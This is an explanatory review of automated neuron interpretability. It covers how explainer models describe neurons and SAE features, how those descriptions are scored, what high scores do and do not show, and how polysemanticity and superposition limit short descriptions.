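Average scores declined with depth in GPT-2 XL, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise again. Choi and colleagues found this dip with the original GPT-4o-mini, the distilled version and the 8B Llama explainer, which suggests that no single explainer causes it. However, the three explainers are closely related, and the same simulator scored all of their descriptions.

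In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the distribution of scores has two peaks instead of one. These layers seem to contain one group of neurons that the explainer describes fairly well and another that it describes poorly, with fewer in between. An average score of 0.5 in such a layer wouldn't be typical of its neurons.

One possible reason for the low scores is that exemplars leave out useful evidence. A highlighted token shows where a neuron fired but not which earlier words made it fire. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the activations of 128 random neurons in each layer of the same model back to the words that caused them. The preceding eight tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. Deeper neurons depend increasingly on words further back, and the explainer has to infer which ones.

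*ADAG* gives the explainer this missing evidence by highlighting the tokens that contributed most to the activation. To show the effects of a firing, it lists possible next tokens and how much the neurons raised or lowered each one. The researchers tested this on eight groups of neurons that people had already picked out from a circuit for naming the capital of Texas. A human expert also wrote descriptions from the same evidence, and language models simulated the neurons using each set of descriptions.

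| | Machine | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the group | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| What the group does to the next token | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The machine's descriptions of causes beat the expert's for four of the eight groups and lost for the other four. Its descriptions of effects won for seven groups and tied for one. Describing effects involves reading lists of numbers for many candidate words, which may suit a language model better than a person. Arora and colleagues did not score descriptions made from ordinary exemplars for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the extra evidence helped. The eight hand-picked groups are also much easier to describe than random neurons.

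### Explainers that run experiments

An explainer that only reads exemplars cannot test its guesses on new inputs. MAIA, a 2024 system that Atkinson and Feucht describe in their class notes, lets GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, run such tests on neurons in image models. MAIA looks at the images that most activate a neuron, generates or edits pictures to test a guess, records the activations and plans another experiment. The researchers also tested MAIA on artificial neurons whose true function they knew. Human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of MILAN, the earlier one-pass method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools.

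More recent systems use similar loops on various targets. *LINE* (2026) has a language model propose new labels for vision neurons after seeing how its earlier labels scored. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an agent to test and refine hypotheses about SAE features. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies components such as attention heads, and its instructions require it to intervene on the component before settling on an answer.

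There is less evidence for single neurons in language models. In 2023, OpenAI raised the scores somewhat by revising descriptions in light of counterexamples. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite its descriptions in response to their scores, which raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. There was little further improvement after five rounds, so the gains from repeated revision level off, as they do with repeated sampling.

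Both curves flatten for a particular explainer, however, and researchers have used modest explainers. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) tabulates the models used to write descriptions, and the most capable are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Several studies from 2026 still use that generation: *NeuronScope* uses GPT-4o, and *ADAG* uses the 8B explainer from 2024 to describe causes. A stronger model might spot patterns that these miss. Capability does make some difference for SAE features, since EleutherAI found that open models explained them somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimated that explaining 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude.

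There is also direct evidence that the neurons limit the scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) kept the explainer fixed and changed the subject model. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons in each model from the text that activated them most. It then used each description to sort 20 new examples by whether the neuron was active or silent, a task where guessing would get half right. Average accuracy was 56.5% for an ordinary small transformer, 66.7% for one with 32 times as many neurons, and 86.6% for a model of that larger size trained to keep only a few neurons active at once.

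## Does a high-scoring description say what the neuron does?

OpenAI's best descriptions have simulation scores of 0.8 or more. Other researchers have since tested the descriptions more directly, by writing new texts to fit them and by changing the neurons' activations. Even the highest-scoring descriptions did poorly on both tests.

### Firing on all and only the right texts

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats a description as a set of texts. The description "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001" and so on, plus longer strings such as "the year before 2002". It is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every text in the set and on no text outside it. Two standard measures count the two possible kinds of error:

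precision = (texts that fit the description and activate the neuron) / (texts that fit the description)

recall = (texts that fit the description and activate the neuron) / (texts that activate the neuron)

A description that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

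The researchers sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covers them. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed the faulty ones.

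GPT-4's descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. The neurons did not activate on about a third of the texts that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions missed half of the texts that activated the neurons. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions do contain information about their neurons. Precision was higher for descriptions of spelling patterns (0.78) than for all others (0.62).

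Some of the errors show what the explainer missed. One neuron described as "days of the week" also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and it tends to stay silent on days that don't follow "on". It seems to respond to a grammatical pattern in which days of the week often appear. Another neuron, described as "small or minor changes", fires about as strongly on "major", "drastic" and "enormous". The researchers found at least six such confusions with opposites among the 100 descriptions they inspected. More often, the other texts that activated a neuron were unrelated to its description but had something in common with one another, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

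The test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI's interpretation of 0.8 concerned only strong activations, so some of the texts that the descriptions left out may activate the neuron only weakly. The precision figure also gives rare and common examples equal weight, because GPT-3.5 chose them from a list without regard to how often they occur. In ordinary text, precision could be higher or lower than 0.64.

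Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. The score may still separate good descriptions from bad ones over its full range, because these neurons all scored between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation. But among these high scores, a description that scores 0.95 is apparently no more accurate than one that scores 0.82.

Vague wording makes descriptions harder to test. More than 30% of the descriptions GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL neurons contain the phrase "related to". Another common form is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. A simulator may apply such a phrase differently than a person would.

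### Why broad descriptions score well

EleutherAI illustrates two opposite mistakes with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", much like OpenAI's "don't stop" neuron. The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

Suppose that "stop" occurs 100 times in a million tokens of text: 20 times after "don't", 10 times after "won't" and 70 times elsewhere. A neuron with this pattern fires equally strongly on the first 30 and never on anything else. In OpenAI's test, say that three of the five top excerpts contain "don't stop" and two contain "won't stop". The five random excerpts have only 320 tokens between them, so there is a 97% chance that none of them contains "stop" at all. A simulator that applies each description perfectly would then produce these results:

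| | "The word stop" | "Stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all text | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Recall, all text | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| F1, all text | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Correlation, all text | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Correlation, top and random excerpts | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The broad description is wrong about 70 of the 100 occurrences of "stop", yet it gets a perfect score on the top and random excerpts because none of the 70 is in them. The narrow description loses points because its mistakes are all on texts that activate the neuron, and the test includes many of them. Correlation ranks the two descriptions correctly when computed on all the text, so correlation itself isn't the problem.

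Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by testing 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They took a unit with a correct description and made the description too narrow by deleting half of its labels at random, or too broad by adding wrong labels. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Ordinary correlation, F1 and three other measures passed, but correlation on a mixture of top and random excerpts failed.

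Recall by itself also failed. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on other animals. "Pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1, even though "animal" is too broad, because every picture that activates the neuron fits both descriptions. People make the same error when they check a description only against the neuron's top exemplars, because they don't see pictures that fit the description but fail to activate the neuron.

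### Cheaper scores and what they catch

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduces scores for SAE features that need less. The same methods work for neurons. The scores measure how well the description works as a classifier, separating text that activates the feature or neuron from text that doesn't. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting whether it is active at all captures most of its behaviour.

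In detection, a language model called the scorer reads the description and five short excerpts, and picks out the excerpts that should activate the feature. It doesn't have to identify the activating tokens. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that should activate the feature. If positive and negative examples are equally common, guessing would be right about half the time in both tasks.

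| Score | What the scorer predicts | Errors that it tends to catch | Errors that it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation on every token | Wrong position or strength | Descriptions that are too broad, if the test uses top and random excerpts |
| Detection | Which excerpts activate the feature | Wrong topic or context | Wrong token within the right excerpt |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the right ones | Wrong kind of token | Missing context |
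| Intervention | Whether the description fits text written with the feature turned up | Wrong effect on the output | Wrong account of what activates the feature |

The same description can score very differently on different tests. One description, for a feature of the open model Gemma 2 9B, was about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised such verbs when they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear almost everywhere and the description was little help in choosing between excerpts. Another description, of web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish links from other text, while the simulator had to predict which part of each link would activate the feature.

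Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one scoring method. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation.

The lower cost makes it practical to test weak activations as well as strong ones. One feature responded to "buffer", meaning something that separates or protects, and also, usually less strongly, to "buff" and "Buffy". A description based on the top exemplars covered only that meaning of "buffer", and scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A description based on examples of all strengths scored 0.95 and 0.93. A test using only the strongest activations would have missed this difference. But showing the explainer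 weaker examples doesn't always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, it led the explainer to write a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored barely above chance.

Detection and fuzzing still don't solve the problem with "stop". Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, and a random inactive excerpt is unlikely to contain "stop" in any context. The description "the word stop" would therefore do very well on detection. It would also do well on fuzzing if the wrong marks are on randomly chosen words, as they were in EleutherAI's first version of the test. Near misses, such as "bus stop", would expose the error. When EleutherAI had a language model write texts to fit each description, the texts failed to activate the feature for a significant fraction of the descriptions. Even this test can miss an error, because a model asked for sentences with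 "stop" might write "don't stop" every time.

### Whether the model uses the neuron that way

A neuron can fire on exactly the texts its description predicts without affecting what the model does with them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests for an effect by copying activations from one input to another. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and insert that value while the model processes the sentence about 2023. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001.

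They tested six concepts in GPT-2 XL, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together account for 27% of GPT-4's descriptions. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and the researchers used only inputs that GPT-2 XL already handled correctly. Since one neuron might have too small an effect to notice, they swapped whole groups of neurons at once, from 1% to 100% of those under study. They chose each group in three ways:

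- by the scores of GPT-4's descriptions for the concept
- by how selectively the neurons fired on the concept's tokens in the test inputs
- at random

On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random groups, and they did better only for numbers. Groups chosen by their firing had far larger effects, although that method had the advantage of using the test inputs. Choosing neurons by their descriptions would therefore have been almost no help to someone editing the facts about capitals stored in GPT-2 XL.

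The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. In the first layer, where the effects were most concentrated, they had to swap the most selective 20% of neurons, or 1,280 neurons in GPT-2 XL, to get 80% of the effect. So even a perfect description of one neuron would have failed a test that requires that neuron to control the answer. This part of the result is evidence against using single neurons as the unit of analysis, more than against GPT-4's ability to explain them.

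Intervention scoring, the last of the scores in the table above, asks for less. Paulo and colleagues turn up one feature while the subject model writes some text, and then measure whether the text makes the description more plausible to the scorer:

S = average of [log p(description | text with the feature turned up) − log p(description | normal text)]

Turning a feature up far enough can make the model repeat a few words endlessly, output that would be easy to describe. For a fair comparison, the researchers use interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount.

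Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. One feature in Gemma 2 9B has no simple description in terms of its inputs, but turning it up makes the model write words related to reputation. EleutherAI reports a feature in Pythia that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks and promotes "she", "her" and "herself". A low score on an input test can therefore mean that the explainer looked at the feature's inputs when it should have looked at its effect on the output.

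### Describing the output as well as the input

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares descriptions written from units' effects with the usual kind. It tests two methods of finding those effects. VocabProj, which takes less compute, rescales the unit's output vector (w_out, for a neuron) and multiplies it by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens. This shows which tokens the unit directly promotes or suppresses. TokenChange sets the unit to a high activation on 32 short texts and records which tokens' scores change most. GPT-4o-mini then turns each method's list of tokens into a description.

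The researchers also tested each description against the unit's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passes if the first five produce the higher average activation. For the output test, the subject model writes text with the unit turned up, and then with each of two random units turned up instead. A judge model picks which of the three sets of texts matches the description, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

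They ran the input test on 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| How the description was made | Passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Top exemplars | 85.6% |
| Top exemplars, best of many attempts (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% |

These percentages look much better than the precision and recall figures for GPT-2 XL, but the test is much easier. An unrelated description would pass about half the time, and "the word stop" would pass if just one of the five sentences contained "don't stop".

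On the output test, the order reversed. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on exemplars passed 49.2% of the time, VocabProj descriptions 56.5% and TokenChange descriptions 54.9%. The output-based methods also beat Choi and colleagues' descriptions on Llama's neurons. Combining the methods raised the rate to about 66% for residual-stream features, but only to 45–50% for units in MLP blocks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP units may be harder to steer because each MLP block changes the residual stream only gradually.

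The two kinds of description can both be correct and still differ. One feature fires on text about business and finance, and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would reveal alone. In a manual comparison of exemplar and VocabProj descriptions for 100 SAE features that had passed both tests, the two were similar in 41% of cases and described different aspects that made sense together in 23%. In another 23%, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the exemplar description, and in 13% there was no clear connection.

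Descriptions based on a feature's output can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 SAE features that had never been active on a large collection of text, using the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 576 of the features. These features could not have been described from exemplars alone, because they had none.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their output test is fairly noisy. They also didn't distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it, which matters for gated neurons because a single gated neuron can do both.

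### Whether the same description gets the same score twice

A measurement should give roughly the same result when someone repeats it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from July 2026, repeated the scoring of SAE features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measures repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature's score is the same every time, and the researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when the scores aren't repeatable at all.

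| What changed between runs | Simulation (Pythia / Apertus) | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |

Rewording a description hardly affected its score, which suggests that the scorer responds to meaning. Changing the examples affected the score a great deal. For one Pythia feature, five draws of examples led to almost identical descriptions, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while their detection score was 0.65 every time. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

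The researchers also compared these effects with the effect of the SAE's design, which many studies use the scores to compare. In their full breakdown for simulation scores on Pythia, the draw of examples accounts for 50% of the variance, the collection of text for 38% and the SAE's design for 2%. In their main text, the figures are 59% for the draw and under 7% for the design. On either set of figures, a small difference in average score between two studies could easily come from their choice of test text.

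However, the average simulation score over all the Pythia features varied surprisingly widely across the five random draws (0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12). With 239 features, chance differences in each feature's own examples should move the average by only about 0.02. Something shared by all the features must have changed between draws, so the experiment may overstate how much noise comes from sampling alone. Choi and colleagues' scores for Llama neurons changed much less from one set of text to another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also used only one scorer model and one layer of each subject model, and didn't test neurons.

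Even a perfectly repeatable score wouldn't show that the model had learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random parameters. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those of features from the trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network gives different tokens different vectors, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on one particular word. A description of that feature would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the model does with it.

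### What a score of 0.8 supports

A correlation of 0.8 means that the predictions account for 64% of the variance in the neuron's activations on the test excerpts (0.8² = 0.64). In similar text, the description probably picks out most of the places where the neuron fires strongly. That is good enough for a search, because someone looking for neurons that respond to legal language can read the descriptions, choose candidates and test them on new text, and a false lead wastes only a little time.

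A high score doesn't show that a neuron ignores the concepts missing from its description. If an auditor searches the descriptions for deception and finds no mention of it, some of the neurons could still respond to deception. Even among the best-described neurons in GPT-2 XL, the descriptions missed half of the texts that activated the neuron, and nearly all the other neurons have lower scores. A score of 0.8 also doesn't justify switching a neuron off to remove the concept in its description, because the score doesn't measure the neuron's effects. To measure those effects, the auditor would have to change the activation and see what the model does.

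## Why do single neurons resist a short description?

A human expert and a language model tend to describe the same neurons badly, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the neurons. Researchers have proposed that a neuron may respond to many unrelated things, have much of its effect at activations too weak to appear among its exemplars, have a role that is visible only in the model's output, or represent something for which people have no word. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others, and more than one can apply to the same neuron.

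### Several unrelated meanings

Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both. Most of the evidence concerns only the first condition.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, came across such neurons while looking for specialised ones. They searched Pythia models for neurons that fire on a two-word phrase, such as "prime factors" or "social security", but not on either word without the other. For each of 21 phrases, they found many neurons that seemed to do this almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest, 70-million-parameter model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant").

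This neuron's top examples don't show this variety. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 were German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). An explainer would reasonably describe it as a neuron for those words, and that description could score well on a test made of top and random excerpts.

Some neurons seem to have a single meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French text, for code in the programming language Go and for US patent documents. When they set the French neuron in the smallest model to zero, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8%, while other text was almost unaffected. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same experiment raised the error by only 0.2%. They warn that proving such a neuron has just one meaning is extremely difficult, partly because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in the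 sample. The French neuron also fires on French names in text written in other languages.

One possible reason for the difference is that the language of a text affects nearly every prediction, so it may be useful enough to have its own neuron, while a particular phrase matters only occasionally. A mix of specialised and shared neurons would also fit the two-peaked distribution of scores that Choi and colleagues found in some layers of Llama.

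### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in very small networks. Each network receives a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the directions the network assigns to the features, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Three equally important and equally rare features fit best into two numbers when their directions are 120 degrees apart.

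For example, let the features be the phrases "prime factors", "social security" and "trade winds", with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the two hidden numbers are neurons, their activations are:

| Phrase present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "prime factors" | 1 | 0 |
| "social security" | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| "trade winds" | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A complete description of neuron 1 has to mention all three phrases, and a complete description of neuron 2 has to mention two. Yet the network represents only three simple things, each with a short name.

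To recover a phrase, the network takes the dot product of the two activations with that phrase's direction. When only "prime factors" is present, the results for the three phrases are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero. When "social security" is also present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers both phrases at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, that no decoder can distinguish this case from the one in which no phrase is present.

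Superposition works well when such collisions are rare. If each phrase is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.03% of tokens, or one in a hundred of the tokens where any phrase is present. Different two-word phrases can't end on the same token, which is why Gurnee and colleagues consider them especially suited to superposition.

The triangle requires activations that can be negative, as they can in Llama's gated neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks whose hidden neurons could not have negative activations, which is closer to GPT-2. In one setting, with ten features and five neurons, the three most important features each got their own neuron, and the next three shared the other two. One feature activated the first shared neuron, another activated the second, and the last activated both, so each shared neuron had two unrelated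 meanings. When features were present at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so each neuron would respond to four features.

A neuron in a real layer could respond to many more features. If a layer of 14,336 neurons held 100,000 features and spread each over three neurons, the average neuron would respond to about 21 features.

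Gurnee and colleagues found a real case that resembles the toy networks. Three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model fire on "social security", but each also fires on other text, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separates "social security" from everything else almost perfectly, which none of the three neurons does alone.

Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that they also arise when a network has enough neurons for its features but the features don't line up with them. If two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the first neuron responds equally to both, even though there are two neurons for two features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which random starting weights led to polysemantic neurons in networks with spare capacity. Adding neurons would give the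 features more room but wouldn't necessarily align them with individual neurons. That may be why, in *Sparse Transformer*, extra neurons alone improved the descriptions much less than extra neurons that training kept mostly inactive.

The meanings that share a neuron can be related. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features that never occur together tend to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. This would give neurons odd mixtures of meanings. But Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that when features often occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap helps. Features with related meanings then form clusters. A neuron that responds to one of these clusters might have a short description, such as "words about cooking".

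### The cost of naming too few meanings

A simple calculation illustrates how much polysemantic neurons could lower the simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires with equal strength on n unrelated things, each of which is present on a share ε of tokens, and no two of which occur together. The description names k of them and nothing else, and the simulator applies it perfectly. The neuron is then active on a share nε of tokens, and the simulator predicts activity on a share kε, always correctly. The correlation is

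r = (kε − nε·kε) / √[nε(1 − nε) × kε(1 − kε)]

= √(k/n) × √[(1 − nε) / (1 − kε)]

The last factor is never more than 1, and it is close to 1 when the things are rare. The score is therefore at most about √(k/n). For a neuron with five meanings, this gives:

| Meanings named | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.45 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.63 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.77 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.89 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 |

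A description that covers three of the five meanings, with no false alarms, still scores below 0.8, which OpenAI took as a good score. The average of 0.15 for GPT-2 XL would correspond to covering one meaning out of 44. We can't infer from this how many meanings its neurons have, because weak explanations and simulator errors also lowered the average.

A vaguer description can lower the score just as much. If it covers all n meanings but applies to m equally common things in total, its score is at most √(n/m), by the same algebra. A phrase like "technical terms" that covers a neuron's five meanings and 20 other things would score at most 0.45, the same as naming only one of the five. When the meanings have nothing in common, a short phrase usually has to leave some out or include things the neuron doesn't respond to.

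The explainer can also describe only the meanings that appear in its exemplars. If a neuron has five equally strong and equally common meanings, five randomly drawn exemplars show 3.4 of them on average, and all five only 4% of the time. Twenty exemplars show all five 94% of the time. OpenAI's five exemplars could therefore have missed part of a neuron's behaviour that the 10 to 20 exemplars used by Choi and colleagues would show.

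Extra exemplars help less when some meanings activate the neuron more strongly than others. Suppose one meaning produces an activation of 10 and the other four produce 2. The top exemplars would all show the strong meaning, and a description of it alone would score 10/√(10² + 4 × 2²), or 0.93, even when scored on all the text. Weak meanings therefore don't explain low scores, but they are a reason to distrust high scores if the weak activations affect the model's behavior.

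### Behaviour below the top activations

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations. They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier whose "neurons" are channels that respond to the same pattern anywhere in an image. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and error changed on each image in a large test set. They added up the absolute changes and calculated what share came from the images that activated the channel most.

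| Images included | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

Each image in the top 0.2% has almost eight times the average effect, but these images are so few that they contribute little in total. MILAN, the earlier system for describing vision neurons, uses only the top 0.03%. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, with the top 10% of images accounting for 12% of it at the start of the network and 39% at the end.

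These shares may not hold for language models. A channel's average over a whole image is seldom exactly zero, so removing the channel has some effect on almost every image, and many tiny effects can add up to a large total. A language-model neuron that is nearly inactive on most tokens would have a larger share of its effect at its highest activations.

A neuron's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. Channel 136 of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Haider and colleagues found something similar in language models when they recorded activations on news articles and other texts with known topics. A unit's values for each topic form a bell curve with its own centre. They then tried to remove a topic from a model by changing a unit only when its activation was in that topic's range. This did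 up to 25 percentage points less damage to other topics than switching the unit off. However, their units are coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers, not MLP neurons, and their topics are as broad as "business" and "sports". The experiment supports the idea that an activation's strength carries information about its meaning, but it doesn't show how often this is true of MLP neurons.

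The choice of text can hide meanings too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of text for the sentences that most activated units of BERT, an early language model. For unit 221, the top sentences in questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they began with dates, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and cases. The 25 units in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

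Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of these units and 82% of random directions, so the patterns alone don't show that the units are polysemantic. The units were also vector coordinates rather than MLP neurons, so there was little reason to expect them to be special. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the patterns partly to the narrow range of each collection and partly to BERT's tendency to give similar sentences similar vectors. The top sentences for any direction can therefore share a theme that the direction doesn't stand for, and an explainer that reads only top sentences from one collection can't detect this.

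### Roles in the output and concepts without a name

A neuron may exist mainly to correct the side effects of another. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compute the absolute values of its inputs with fewer neurons than a separate calculation for each would need. In one resulting arrangement, described by Shi and colleagues, a feature activates an unrelated output, and another neuron suppresses that output in the same cases. That neuron's exemplars would show when it fires, but not that it cancels an error. A description based on its output would at least reveal the suppression. Because this evidence comes from a toy network, it doesn't show how many neurons in a language model have such a role.

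Some neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, whether or not people can name it. Elhage and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, discovers a chemical structure that nobody yet understands.

Their toy networks contain a simpler case. In one network with five neurons, one neuron seems to separate the features that matter most to training from those that matter less. If a language model had such a neuron, readers might see nothing in common among its exemplars. An explainer would probably list a few of them or give a vague phrase, and the neuron would look polysemantic even though it had a single function.

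The proposed cause with the least direct evidence is that some neurons represent concepts that have no name. When an explainer fails to find a good description, that may be the reason, or a better explainer might find one. Barez and colleagues say that researchers have done little work on concepts that don't match human categories. One check is to sort a neuron's exemplars into groups. If each group has a good description, a list of ordinary concepts may be enough to describe the neuron.

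### Several descriptions for one neuron

Oikarinen and Weng replace the single description with a weighted list of up to ten concepts. For an image x, the predicted activation is

s(x) = w1·P(concept 1 | x) + w2·P(concept 2 | x) + …

where P is the probability that the concept is in the image, as judged by a separate model or by people's labels. They fit the weights to the full range of activations instead of just the top. The list for the snow-and-dog channel begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled, and also includes the dogs that a description of the top images misses.

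These lists roughly doubled the correlation with the true activations in ResNet-50, from 0.19 for the best earlier method to 0.38. For MLP neurons in the last block of two vision transformers, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.35 in one and from 0.05 to 0.22 in the other. But a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only 14% of the variance, so most of the behaviour remains unexplained. On ablation scoring, the ResNet-50 lists reached only 0.07 out of 1.

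*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for describing a language model neuron that collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by the neuron's average activation, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. OpenAI had labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

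To test a description, the researchers had a language model write texts that fit it, and measured how often these texts activated the neuron more than ordinary texts did (chance is 0.5).

| | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of PRISM's five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |

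Picking the best of five descriptions raises the score through selection alone. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions belonging to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The best of the real descriptions scored 0.20 higher, so PRISM does capture something about the neurons. But its average description was about as good as the earlier single description for GPT-2 XL, and barely better than guessing for Llama. PRISM always writes five descriptions, whether or not the neuron has five meanings, so some may describe clusters that have little to do with what activates the neuron.

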